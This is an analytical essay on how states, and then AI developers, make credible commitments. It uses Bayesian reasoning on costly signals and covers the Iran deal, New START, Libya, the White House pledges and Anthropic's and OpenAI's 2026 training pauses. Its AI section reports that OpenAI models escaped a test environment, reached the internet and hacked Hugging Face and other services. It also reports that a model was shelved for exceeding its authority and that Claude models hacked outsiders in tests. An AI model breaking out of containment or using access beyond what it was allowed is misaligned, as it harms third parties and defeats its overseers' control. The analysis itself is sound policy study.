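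A state making a concession can ask doubters on the other side what would change their minds. In April 1953 President Eisenhower named a few acts that would show Soviet sincerity, including signing a treaty to end the occupation of Austria. The Soviet Union signed that treaty in May 1955 and withdrew its troops within months. Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva that July, in the first such summit in ten years. Secretary of State Dulles had also wanted the treaty, but a year later he was dismissing Soviet troop cuts. Meeting the American test had opened talks without changing his basic view.

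If the receiver names the test beforehand, a sceptic will find it harder to decide afterwards that any hostile state would have passed. But a hostile state can prepare for a test it knows about, so the receiver should choose an act that would hurt a hostile state even with plenty of warning, such as giving up the bridging equipment its army would need for an invasion. The sender should ask what the receiver will do in return, because a demand with no promised response may just lead to another.

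The sender should also choose a concession that the doubters already recognise as a sacrifice. If the rival's generals have complained for years about a particular missile, they will find it hard to call that missile worthless after the sender gives it up. When only the sender understands the sacrifice, it can publish the budget or let foreign officers talk to the commanders who opposed the decision.

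Asking people to imagine the sender's fears is less reliable. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested this in China and the United States and found that it often made people favour escalation. People who imagine themselves in a rival's place may conclude that the rival has good reason to attack.

A third party may be more persuasive. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues, 2026) found that American foreign policy elites underestimate how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. A statement by an international inspectorate might therefore do more to persuade a doubtful public than officials expect, though sceptics who distrust such bodies could dismiss it too.

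Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, found that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thinking favours diplomacy. Explaining a concession privately a few weeks beforehand gives the other side's officials time to think about it before their committee settles on an interpretation.

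## Keeping a commitment credible when leaders or power change

A government that interprets a rival's concession correctly may still doubt that it will last. Inspectors can report what the rival did this year, but they cannot predict who will govern it in ten years, or what those leaders will do if their country is much stronger by then.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on American restraint with advanced AI, distinguishes type shifts, such as a change of leader, from power shifts, which can make old penalties trivial. The two can combine because a rival may expect any government nearing dominance to become more aggressive.

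Even perfect evidence of a state's type has limited value because the type can change. Suppose a state is certainly benign today, but each year there is a 5% chance that a hostile government will take over and stay in power. The chance that the state is still benign falls to 60% after ten years and below 50% after fourteen. Under the payoffs used so far, a benign rival could accept being exposed in year ten but not in year twenty. Fresh evidence can keep the estimate high, which is a reason to continue inspections and talks after the initial doubts have gone.

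### Why a rising state's restraint proves little

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight, partly because power shifts. A weak but growing state has to behave well towards stronger states whatever its aims, because they may contain it while they still can if it shows hostile aims too early. Its good behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will act once it is stronger. Its resolve is a better guide, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing as its power grows.

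Suppose a rising state gives up 20 units of benefit by showing restraint now. A hostile state that expects to gain 50 later, because others trusted it and left it alone, comes out 30 ahead, so it will show restraint. A benign state has no plans to exploit anyone, but it will show restraint too, because being trusted might save it 30 by preventing an arms race. Since both types show restraint, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and other states learn little about which type they face.

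Demanding a larger sacrifice makes matters worse. If restraint required a sacrifice of 40, the benign state would refuse and the hostile one would still accept. In Kydd's model, a workable first step always exists because both types gain equally from being believed, whereas here the hostile type gains more. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about any sacrifice that doesn't depend on what the state does later. An aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power gains the most from avoiding a preventive war, so it will always be willing to match a restrained state's sacrifice.

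The result depends on how patient the hostile state is. If the gain of 50 is ten years away and the state values each year at 90% of the year before, the gain is worth only about 17 today. That is less than the 20 it gives up through restraint, so restraint is no longer worthwhile. A rival rarely knows how patient a government is. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) models reassurance when the receiver is unsure of both the sender's aims and its time horizon. In the example above, ten years of good behaviour would be reassuring from an impatient government, but a patient one could behave just as well while planning to expand.

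### Promises that voters don't enforce

A leader who publicly threatens war and means it expects no penalty for the threat, because voters punish only those who back down. Yoder finds few reassurances that a sincere leader can likewise give without disadvantage. A leader could stake his reputation on a pacifist ideology, as Kydd has suggested, but that would also limit his ability to act against an aggressive third country.

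A narrower promise to one rival avoids this problem, but hawkish voters may not mind if the leader breaks it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much voters mind broken peaceful promises. Allies could punish the leader instead, but only if they disapprove of the breach, matter to the state that broke the promise, and have other partners to turn to. Fearon adds that a leader's threat in a crisis binds that leader personally, while a promise meant to last for decades must mostly bind successors who never made it.

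### Working out which issue lies behind an act

A state may also be hostile on one issue and harmless on another. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States has little reason to fear a China that wants the islands for their resources or for national identity, but far more reason to fear one that wants to control shipping.

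A state that wants to avoid alarming others will give a harmless explanation for its actions whether or not it is true. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany claimed that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans. States that are openly bargaining have an incentive to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

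The confusion can also make a state look worse than it is. In the late nineteenth century, Britain and the United States had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere over matters that were far more important to the Americans. As American power grew, these disputes ended in Washington's favour, and the two countries' aims on the remaining issues turned out to be largely compatible. Yoder suggests that China and the United States might follow the same path, though nobody can yet tell.

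Observers learn most from acts that only one of the explanations would predict. In March 1939 Germany occupied Prague, where few inhabitants were German, so its claim to be uniting Germans could not explain the occupation. By then Germany had taken over Czechoslovakia's border defences.

### The trade-off in reciprocity

Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, found a tradeoff in the usual advice to reward cooperation and punish defection by a rival whose intentions are uncertain. A government that reciprocates closely gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of their aims. A government that reciprocates less closely learns more from a rival's behavior, but loses the cooperation that hostile states would have offered in the short term.

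The following numbers are invented. They assume that half of all rivals are benign:

| Policy towards the rival | Benign rivals that cooperate | Hostile rivals that cooperate | All rivals that cooperate | Trust in a rival that cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punish every act | 90% | 80% | 85% | 53% |
| Respond less closely | 70% | 20% | 45% | 78% |

Under the stricter policy, the government gets nearly twice as much cooperation but learns almost nothing from it about what the rival wants. This is worth accepting if the government will always be strong enough to keep up the rewards and punishments. But if the rival will soon be too powerful for them to work, the government will have to decide whether to resist the rival's rise without knowing its aims. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the trade-off with British policy before the First World War and apply it to American policy towards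 China.

Yoder describes two ways for a declining state to get better evidence of a rival's intentions. It can adopt limited containment and maintain it however well the rival behaves. In the earlier example, this might cut a hostile state's later gain from 50 to 15, so that it would no longer forgo 20 by showing restraint. A benign state might still do so if containment cut its gain only from 30 to 25. The declining state can also withdraw from a region and watch what the rival does there. If leaving the region alone meant forgoing 60 instead of 20, a hostile state would probably take the opportunity to act.

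Containment can alarm a benign rival and lead it to arm, while a withdrawal may hand territory and people to a hostile rival.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that a bomb needs, and keep only about 203 kg of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had broad powers to check:

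| What the inspectors could watch | For how long |
|---|---|
| The main enrichment site at Natanz, every day if they wished | 15 years |
| Manufacture of the main centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Production of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

If Iran resisted a visit to an undeclared site, a procedure lasting up to 24 days would settle the dispute.

From January 2016 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, twice in 2016 and then corrected this. The findings were strong evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of Iran's aims, because a hostile Iran would also have complied to escape sanctions. American critics worried most that once the limits expired, a richer Iran could legally expand its programme.

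President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He cited Israeli intelligence about Iran's past weapons work and objected that the deal's limits would expire and did not cover missiles. The inspections had worked, but they could not show whether the next American president would keep his predecessor's promise.

Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In 2021 it reduced inspectors' access and started enriching uranium to 60%. By November its enriched uranium stockpile had reached 2,489.7 kg, about twelve times the limit, according to IAEA figures in Radio Farda's *آژانس*. Iran was also investigating whether saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras to attack a centrifuge workshop near Karaj. The agency categorically denied that its cameras had been used this way.

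The inspections then collapsed. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's text of an IAEA report, gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has breached its safeguards obligations, over undeclared nuclear material |
| 13–24 June | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three of them on 22 June |
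| End of June | The agency withdraws all its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| 20 November | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026, and the heaviest fighting eased in April. In September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

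The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that in November the agency still could not establish the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the June 2025 strikes. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to other uses, though that does not mean it had evidence of diversion.

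Military action has followed the agency's findings twice since June 2025, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. This is the trade-off between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even if Iran had no weapons programme, it would now have strong reasons to keep inspectors out, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a programme than it would have been in 2016, though the missing uranium is dangerous whether or not Iran has one.

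### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

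The United States and Russia completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. They paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the United States asked to restart them, and Russia refused.

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying that Russia could not open its nuclear sites to Americans while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's main limits. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the State Department's warning that the lack of inspections threatened the US ability to verify the limit on warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States could therefore check part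 of Russia's promise, but had little more than Russia's word on the most important number, the warhead count.

The United States responded with restrained reciprocity. In June 2023 the US State Department (2023) announced that it was withholding treaty notifications and refusing Russian inspections, but would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. This did not lead Russia to resume participating in the treaty. The US State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russian compliance as of the end of 2024.

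Before New START expired, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than 50 years, no agreement capped the two largest nuclear arsenals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

Trump complained of Russian violations of the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, objected that it did not cover Russia's tactical weapons or China's growing arsenal. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), he called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Power had shifted outside the agreement. A limit that had suited both the United States and Russia no longer satisfied the United States when China, which had not agreed to any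 limit, was catching up.

Little has replaced the treaty. On the day it expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021. The Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for quick arms talks. Nearly eight months later, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

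Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) described the meeting as a chance to work out rules for controlling nuclear arms, but the leaders announced no limits. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a three-way system for communicating in a crisis. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China wants those two countries to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

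The White House said that the three leaders had reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Reaffirming it is no better evidence of restraint in 2026 than it was in 2022.

### Libya and the lesson of 2011

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft began flying its nuclear equipment to Tennessee the following month. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Gaddafi also had American assurances against regime change.

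In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians after Gaddafi's troops attacked an uprising. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October. George W. Bush and Tony Blair had made the deal with Gaddafi, but Barack Obama and David Cameron were in office when the bombing began.

North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. That month, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. In 2018, North Korean officials reacted angrily when John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament.

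Libya may have given these governments an argument for a policy they already preferred. North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and Iran had been enriching uranium for years. Gaddafi also probably wouldn't have had a working bomb by 2011, since most of his centrifuges were still in parts when he gave them up. But even a government that doesn't believe a bomb would have saved him may hesitate to disarm, because the assurances failed once Libya had little left to bargain with.

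### Exchanging in instalments

One remedy is to divide a deal into many small exchanges. Suppose a state holds 400 kg of enriched uranium and its rival has frozen $40 billion of the state's money. If the state ships out all the uranium first, the rival can keep all the money. If they make 20 exchanges, each of 20 kg for $2 billion, neither can gain more than one instalment by cheating. A new government could still abandon the deal halfway through, but the other side would keep the half it had already received.

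The final exchange is a weak point, because a cheater has no later instalments to lose. If both sides expect cheating then, they have less reason to be honest in the exchange before it, and the same applies to each earlier exchange. They can reduce this danger by leaving the number of exchanges open, or by making the last ones small and tying them to trade that will continue afterwards.

Exchanging concessions in instalments works badly when one side can take back its contributions more easily than the other. Iran had to ship out uranium and remove centrifuges before sanctions ended in January 2016, and Trump later restored the American sanctions with a signature. A disarming state should therefore prefer benefits it can keep, such as cash or completed power stations. Libya received its benefits in stages, but no state can deliver an assurance against regime change in stages, because it can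 break the assurance at any time.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has urged Iran to let inspectors return in "incremental steps". Iran could stop if it were attacked, so this would be less risky than opening every site at once. It would still have to worry about what inspectors had learned at the first sites.

### Ratification and the price of leaving

Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran accepted the deal despite this unusually clear warning that American intentions could change with the presidency.

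Iran could have inferred from a two-thirds vote that many of the president's opponents also accepted the deal. If their acceptance cut the yearly chance of a hostile change from 5% to 2%, the chance of the commitment lasting ten years would rise from 60% to 82%. Iran would also have learned something useful from a narrow or failed vote.

Ratification does not prevent a later government from leaving a treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate. Russia's parliament had ratified New START before Putin suspended it.

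Governments can also set penalties for leaving an agreement. The Iran deal did this only for Iran. If Iran broke its promises, any of the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. If the United States left, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying itself. The three European governments opposed the American withdrawal in 2018, but they depended too heavily on American protection and markets to impose a serious penalty.

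A power shift can make any fixed penalty too small to deter a state from breaking its word. A penalty of 60 will deter a state that could gain 50 by doing so, but not if the state grows strong enough to gain 200. Patell and Guest see more promise in refundable deposits, but a deposit that looks enormous to a state today may look small once that state is much richer. The parties could reduce this problem by setting the deposit as a share of the state's economy and topping it up every year.

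### Giving up the option physically

A state can also destroy or hand over what it would need to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If this worked perfectly, its rival would not need to trust later leaders, because even a hostile one could not break the promise.

A state can rebuild most options it gives up, so it matters how long rebuilding would take. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. It rebuilt a large uranium stockpile within about three years of the American withdrawal but never brought the Arak reactor into operation. Giving up the uranium created a delay, which is useful if the rival can detect the rebuilding and respond before it is complete. The rival must also be confident that the state has no second stockpile.

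This remedy is harder for the stronger side to use. The United States could not have given up its ability to bomb Libya without scrapping aircraft it needed elsewhere. It could have let Libya dismantle its programme over ten or fifteen years under inspection, so that Gaddafi kept something to bargain with, but it would have had to accept a partly intact programme throughout.

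## Judging an AI developer's safety commitment

The tests for judging a state's reassurance also apply, with some adjustments, to a company that promises to develop AI safely. Libya could not sue the United States for breaking its assurances, but people who rely on a company's promises are sometimes better placed because companies have to obey the law.

### How a company differs from a state

A company that lies to investors risks lawsuits and fines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed in a share prospectus on 26 October 2026 that it had recently postponed training a new model by more than a month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay publicly five weeks later. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on that announcement, accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Courts are less useful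 when a company openly goes back on a safety promise, since most such promises are not contracts.

A company's staff can also expose it. An engineer can leave an AI company more easily than an official can defect from a government, because the engineer can join a rival without leaving the country. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the full text of each report on its models' risks. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance had access to that text under the policy.

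The largest difference is that an AI developer may mean its promises and still break them, because it cannot fully predict what its models will do. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), though OpenAI had not intended this.

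Outsiders have to estimate both whether a company means its promise and whether it could keep it. If they see a 70% chance that it is sincere and a 60% chance that it is able, the chance that it will keep the promise is 42%. If a real sacrifice by the company raised their estimate of its sincerity to 90%, that chance would rise only to 54%, whereas better evidence of competence that raised the 60% to 90% would bring it to 63%.

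A company's promise of restraint may also do little to calm foreign governments, because the company cannot promise what its own government will do with the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory based in Britain, as an extension of American state power.

### The first application of costly signals

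*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. For example, a public commitment to test models would tie a developer's hands, while building test facilities would be a sunk cost. Continuing to account for the chips in a data centre would impose costs in instalments. Developing models whose workings people can interpret would be expensive at first but might pay for itself later.

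One of the study's three cases concerned companies that release large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In March 2023, OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of its GPT-4 model. The researchers thought the rush to compete after ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed this signal. Anthropic held Claude back until another company released a similar product, and the researchers counted the lost time as an installment cost.

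Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was stronger evidence than publishing a document, because the delay would have been more expensive for a company that cared only about winning customers. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for when Claude had been ready. The delay also did not commit Anthropic to holding back later models, and in March 2024 it released one that it said outperformed GPT-4.

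A CSET study warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it had criticised his company.

### Five questions about a promise

Suppose a developer announces that it will protect its models from theft. A thief would want the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An outsider can turn the announcement into something to check by asking five questions:

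| Question | Answer for the promise to prevent theft |
|---|---|
| What act would keep it? | By a named date, no employee can copy the weights alone |
| Who could observe that? | The company's security staff, or an outside tester with access |
| What would an insincere firm lose? | Almost nothing by promising; money and researchers' time by complying |
| What allows the firm to withdraw? | A phrase such as "where feasible", or its right to rewrite the policy |
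| What has it done before? | Met, missed or moved earlier deadlines |

The third question has two answers because making a promise and keeping it are separate pieces of evidence. Here, a careful firm is one that would give up substantial profit to avoid a serious danger to the public, and any other firm is careless. If half of all firms are careful, and 90% of careful firms and 80% of careless ones would promise to prevent theft, then hearing the promise should raise an outsider's confidence that a firm is careful only from 50% to about 53%.

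If 80% of careful firms that promised the safeguard would build it, but only 20% of careless ones would, a tester's confirmation that a firm had built it would raise trust in that firm to 82%. The firm's own statement would raise trust much less, because a careless firm could say the same without building it.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

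In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, quoting the original wording for each, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. The two agreed on 75.6% at first and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

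The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The scores on individual indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Why a careless firm might meet it too |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | It is advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Membership was enough |
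| Test for every kind of risk in the pledge | 2 of 16 | To find faults that would embarrass it |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | To gain influence with officials |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | To protect its own property |

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the second cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero on its three indicators and none scored full marks, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

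These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company might reasonably keep its security measures secret. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, was also misleading because many companies passed by making no models that produced either. The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against that step.

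The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the group that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing was partly a sign that a company was doing these things anyway.

The July version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model no better than GPT-4 without following them. Nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance, and there was no penalty for a breach.

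### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was closer to an observable act, and four more companies joined it later. Each framework would describe the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

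Anyone could see whether a company had published a framework, and about a dozen of the 20 had done so by the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and took about six months to produce the final version it had promised within three. The promise to stop was much harder to check, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. A careless firm could sign, set a threshold it never expected to reach, and lose very little.

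Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the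 research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

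That argument may be correct, but it is poor evidence of Anthropic's intentions, since a careless firm that wanted to escape an inconvenient promise would use it too. Anthropic also says it knew in 2023 that some later safeguards might be beyond any single company, and hoped governments would help by then. Its pledge therefore depended on others' cooperation from the start, although the wording PC Gamer quotes contained no such condition. But Anthropic did announce and explain the change, which is better than keeping the pledge's wording and ignoring it.

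The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. A model is "highly capable", roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a similar cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
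| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |

A close race against one careless competitor fits neither situation. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may well be the usual case. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post in the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments.

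Anthropic's record gives some support to both its critics and its defenders. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the danger did not warrant protection against them. An April 2026 revision tightened the policy by letting the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, which is easy to check. It has kept that promise so far, with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appearing in August, six months after the first.

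Days after the February revision, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label. According to The Next Web, the dispute arose because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A firm that cared only about government contracts would probably have given way, and outsiders could see the penalty because the Pentagon imposed it. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic cared about those two limits, but weaker evidence about how it will train its next model.

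Abandoning the pause pledge seems to have done the company little harm with investors. Nine months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion. If investors do not impose a reputational penalty, employees, customers or legislators will have to.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

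The accord does better than the 2023 pledges on the first two questions. Outsiders can see whether a company has appointed an auditor and formed a committee, and an auditor can see what the public cannot. But a careless firm would lose little by signing, since it could hire an undemanding auditor, whereas refusing would have meant publicly declining a president's invitation. Careless firms were therefore about as likely to sign as careful ones, so the signatures are little evidence of commitment. If auditors later publish unwelcome findings and the companies act on them, that will be much better evidence.

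### Pauses in training

Promises are cheap compared with stopping work. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had delayed training, and OpenAI reportedly abandoned a product launch:

| Act | Circumstances | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August | Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July | The attack, but not the dates of the pause |
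| OpenAI's 11-day pause from 20 September | A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet | Security weaknesses, which outside testers also found |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests | Whether it went on sale in October, but not why |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | An earlier mention in its share prospectus |

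The August pause affected reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold and that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays". Smaller training runs continued.

A careless firm would probably have paused too. Another breakout could have brought lawsuits, criminal investigations or an order to stop, and OpenAI could hardly have reassured its customers while its models could still attack them. If 95% of careful firms and 70% of careless ones would have paused for two weeks, the pause would raise confidence that a firm is careful from 50% to only about 58%.

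The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards may be more informative. OpenAI estimated the overhead at about 20% of the computing power being monitored. A careless firm would be tempted to save that computing power once public attention had moved on, so a year of monitoring would be better evidence than a two-week pause. But outsiders would need access to the company to know that the monitoring had lasted.

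The September pause shows how little the public can see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but news reports of this appeared only in late October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming, the company had AI agents attack its own research systems, and that the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several more weaknesses.

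A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them seems more honest than one that hides them, but the failures also show that its earlier protections were inadequate. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Someone deciding whether to rely on its promises should consider it more candid than they did before, but also conclude that it had controlled its models less well until then than they had thought.

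OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it did in either pause, since it had planned to launch the model the following month. The news came from the Wall Street Journal, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), so OpenAI was not simply publicizing its own good conduct. Even so, a careless firm might have made the same decision, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for two escapes. The decision would have been stronger evidence if the model's fault had been profitable and hard for customers to notice.

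### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

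No new incident forced the decision, so a careless firm would have been less likely to make it. But Anthropic was under some pressure, because Claude models had hacked outsiders during earlier tests and critics were urging the whole industry to slow down. Some of the work also served the company's own interests, since any developer wants to stop rivals from stealing its weights.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that a pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original date and will not see when training begins. Suppose 40% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones would postpone training for safety. A postponement would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the firm being careful. If another 20% of careless firms would have been late anyway and would call the delay a safety measure, the ratio falls to 4/3. The prospectus makes it less likely that Anthropic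 invented the delay, but it cannot rule out mixed motives.

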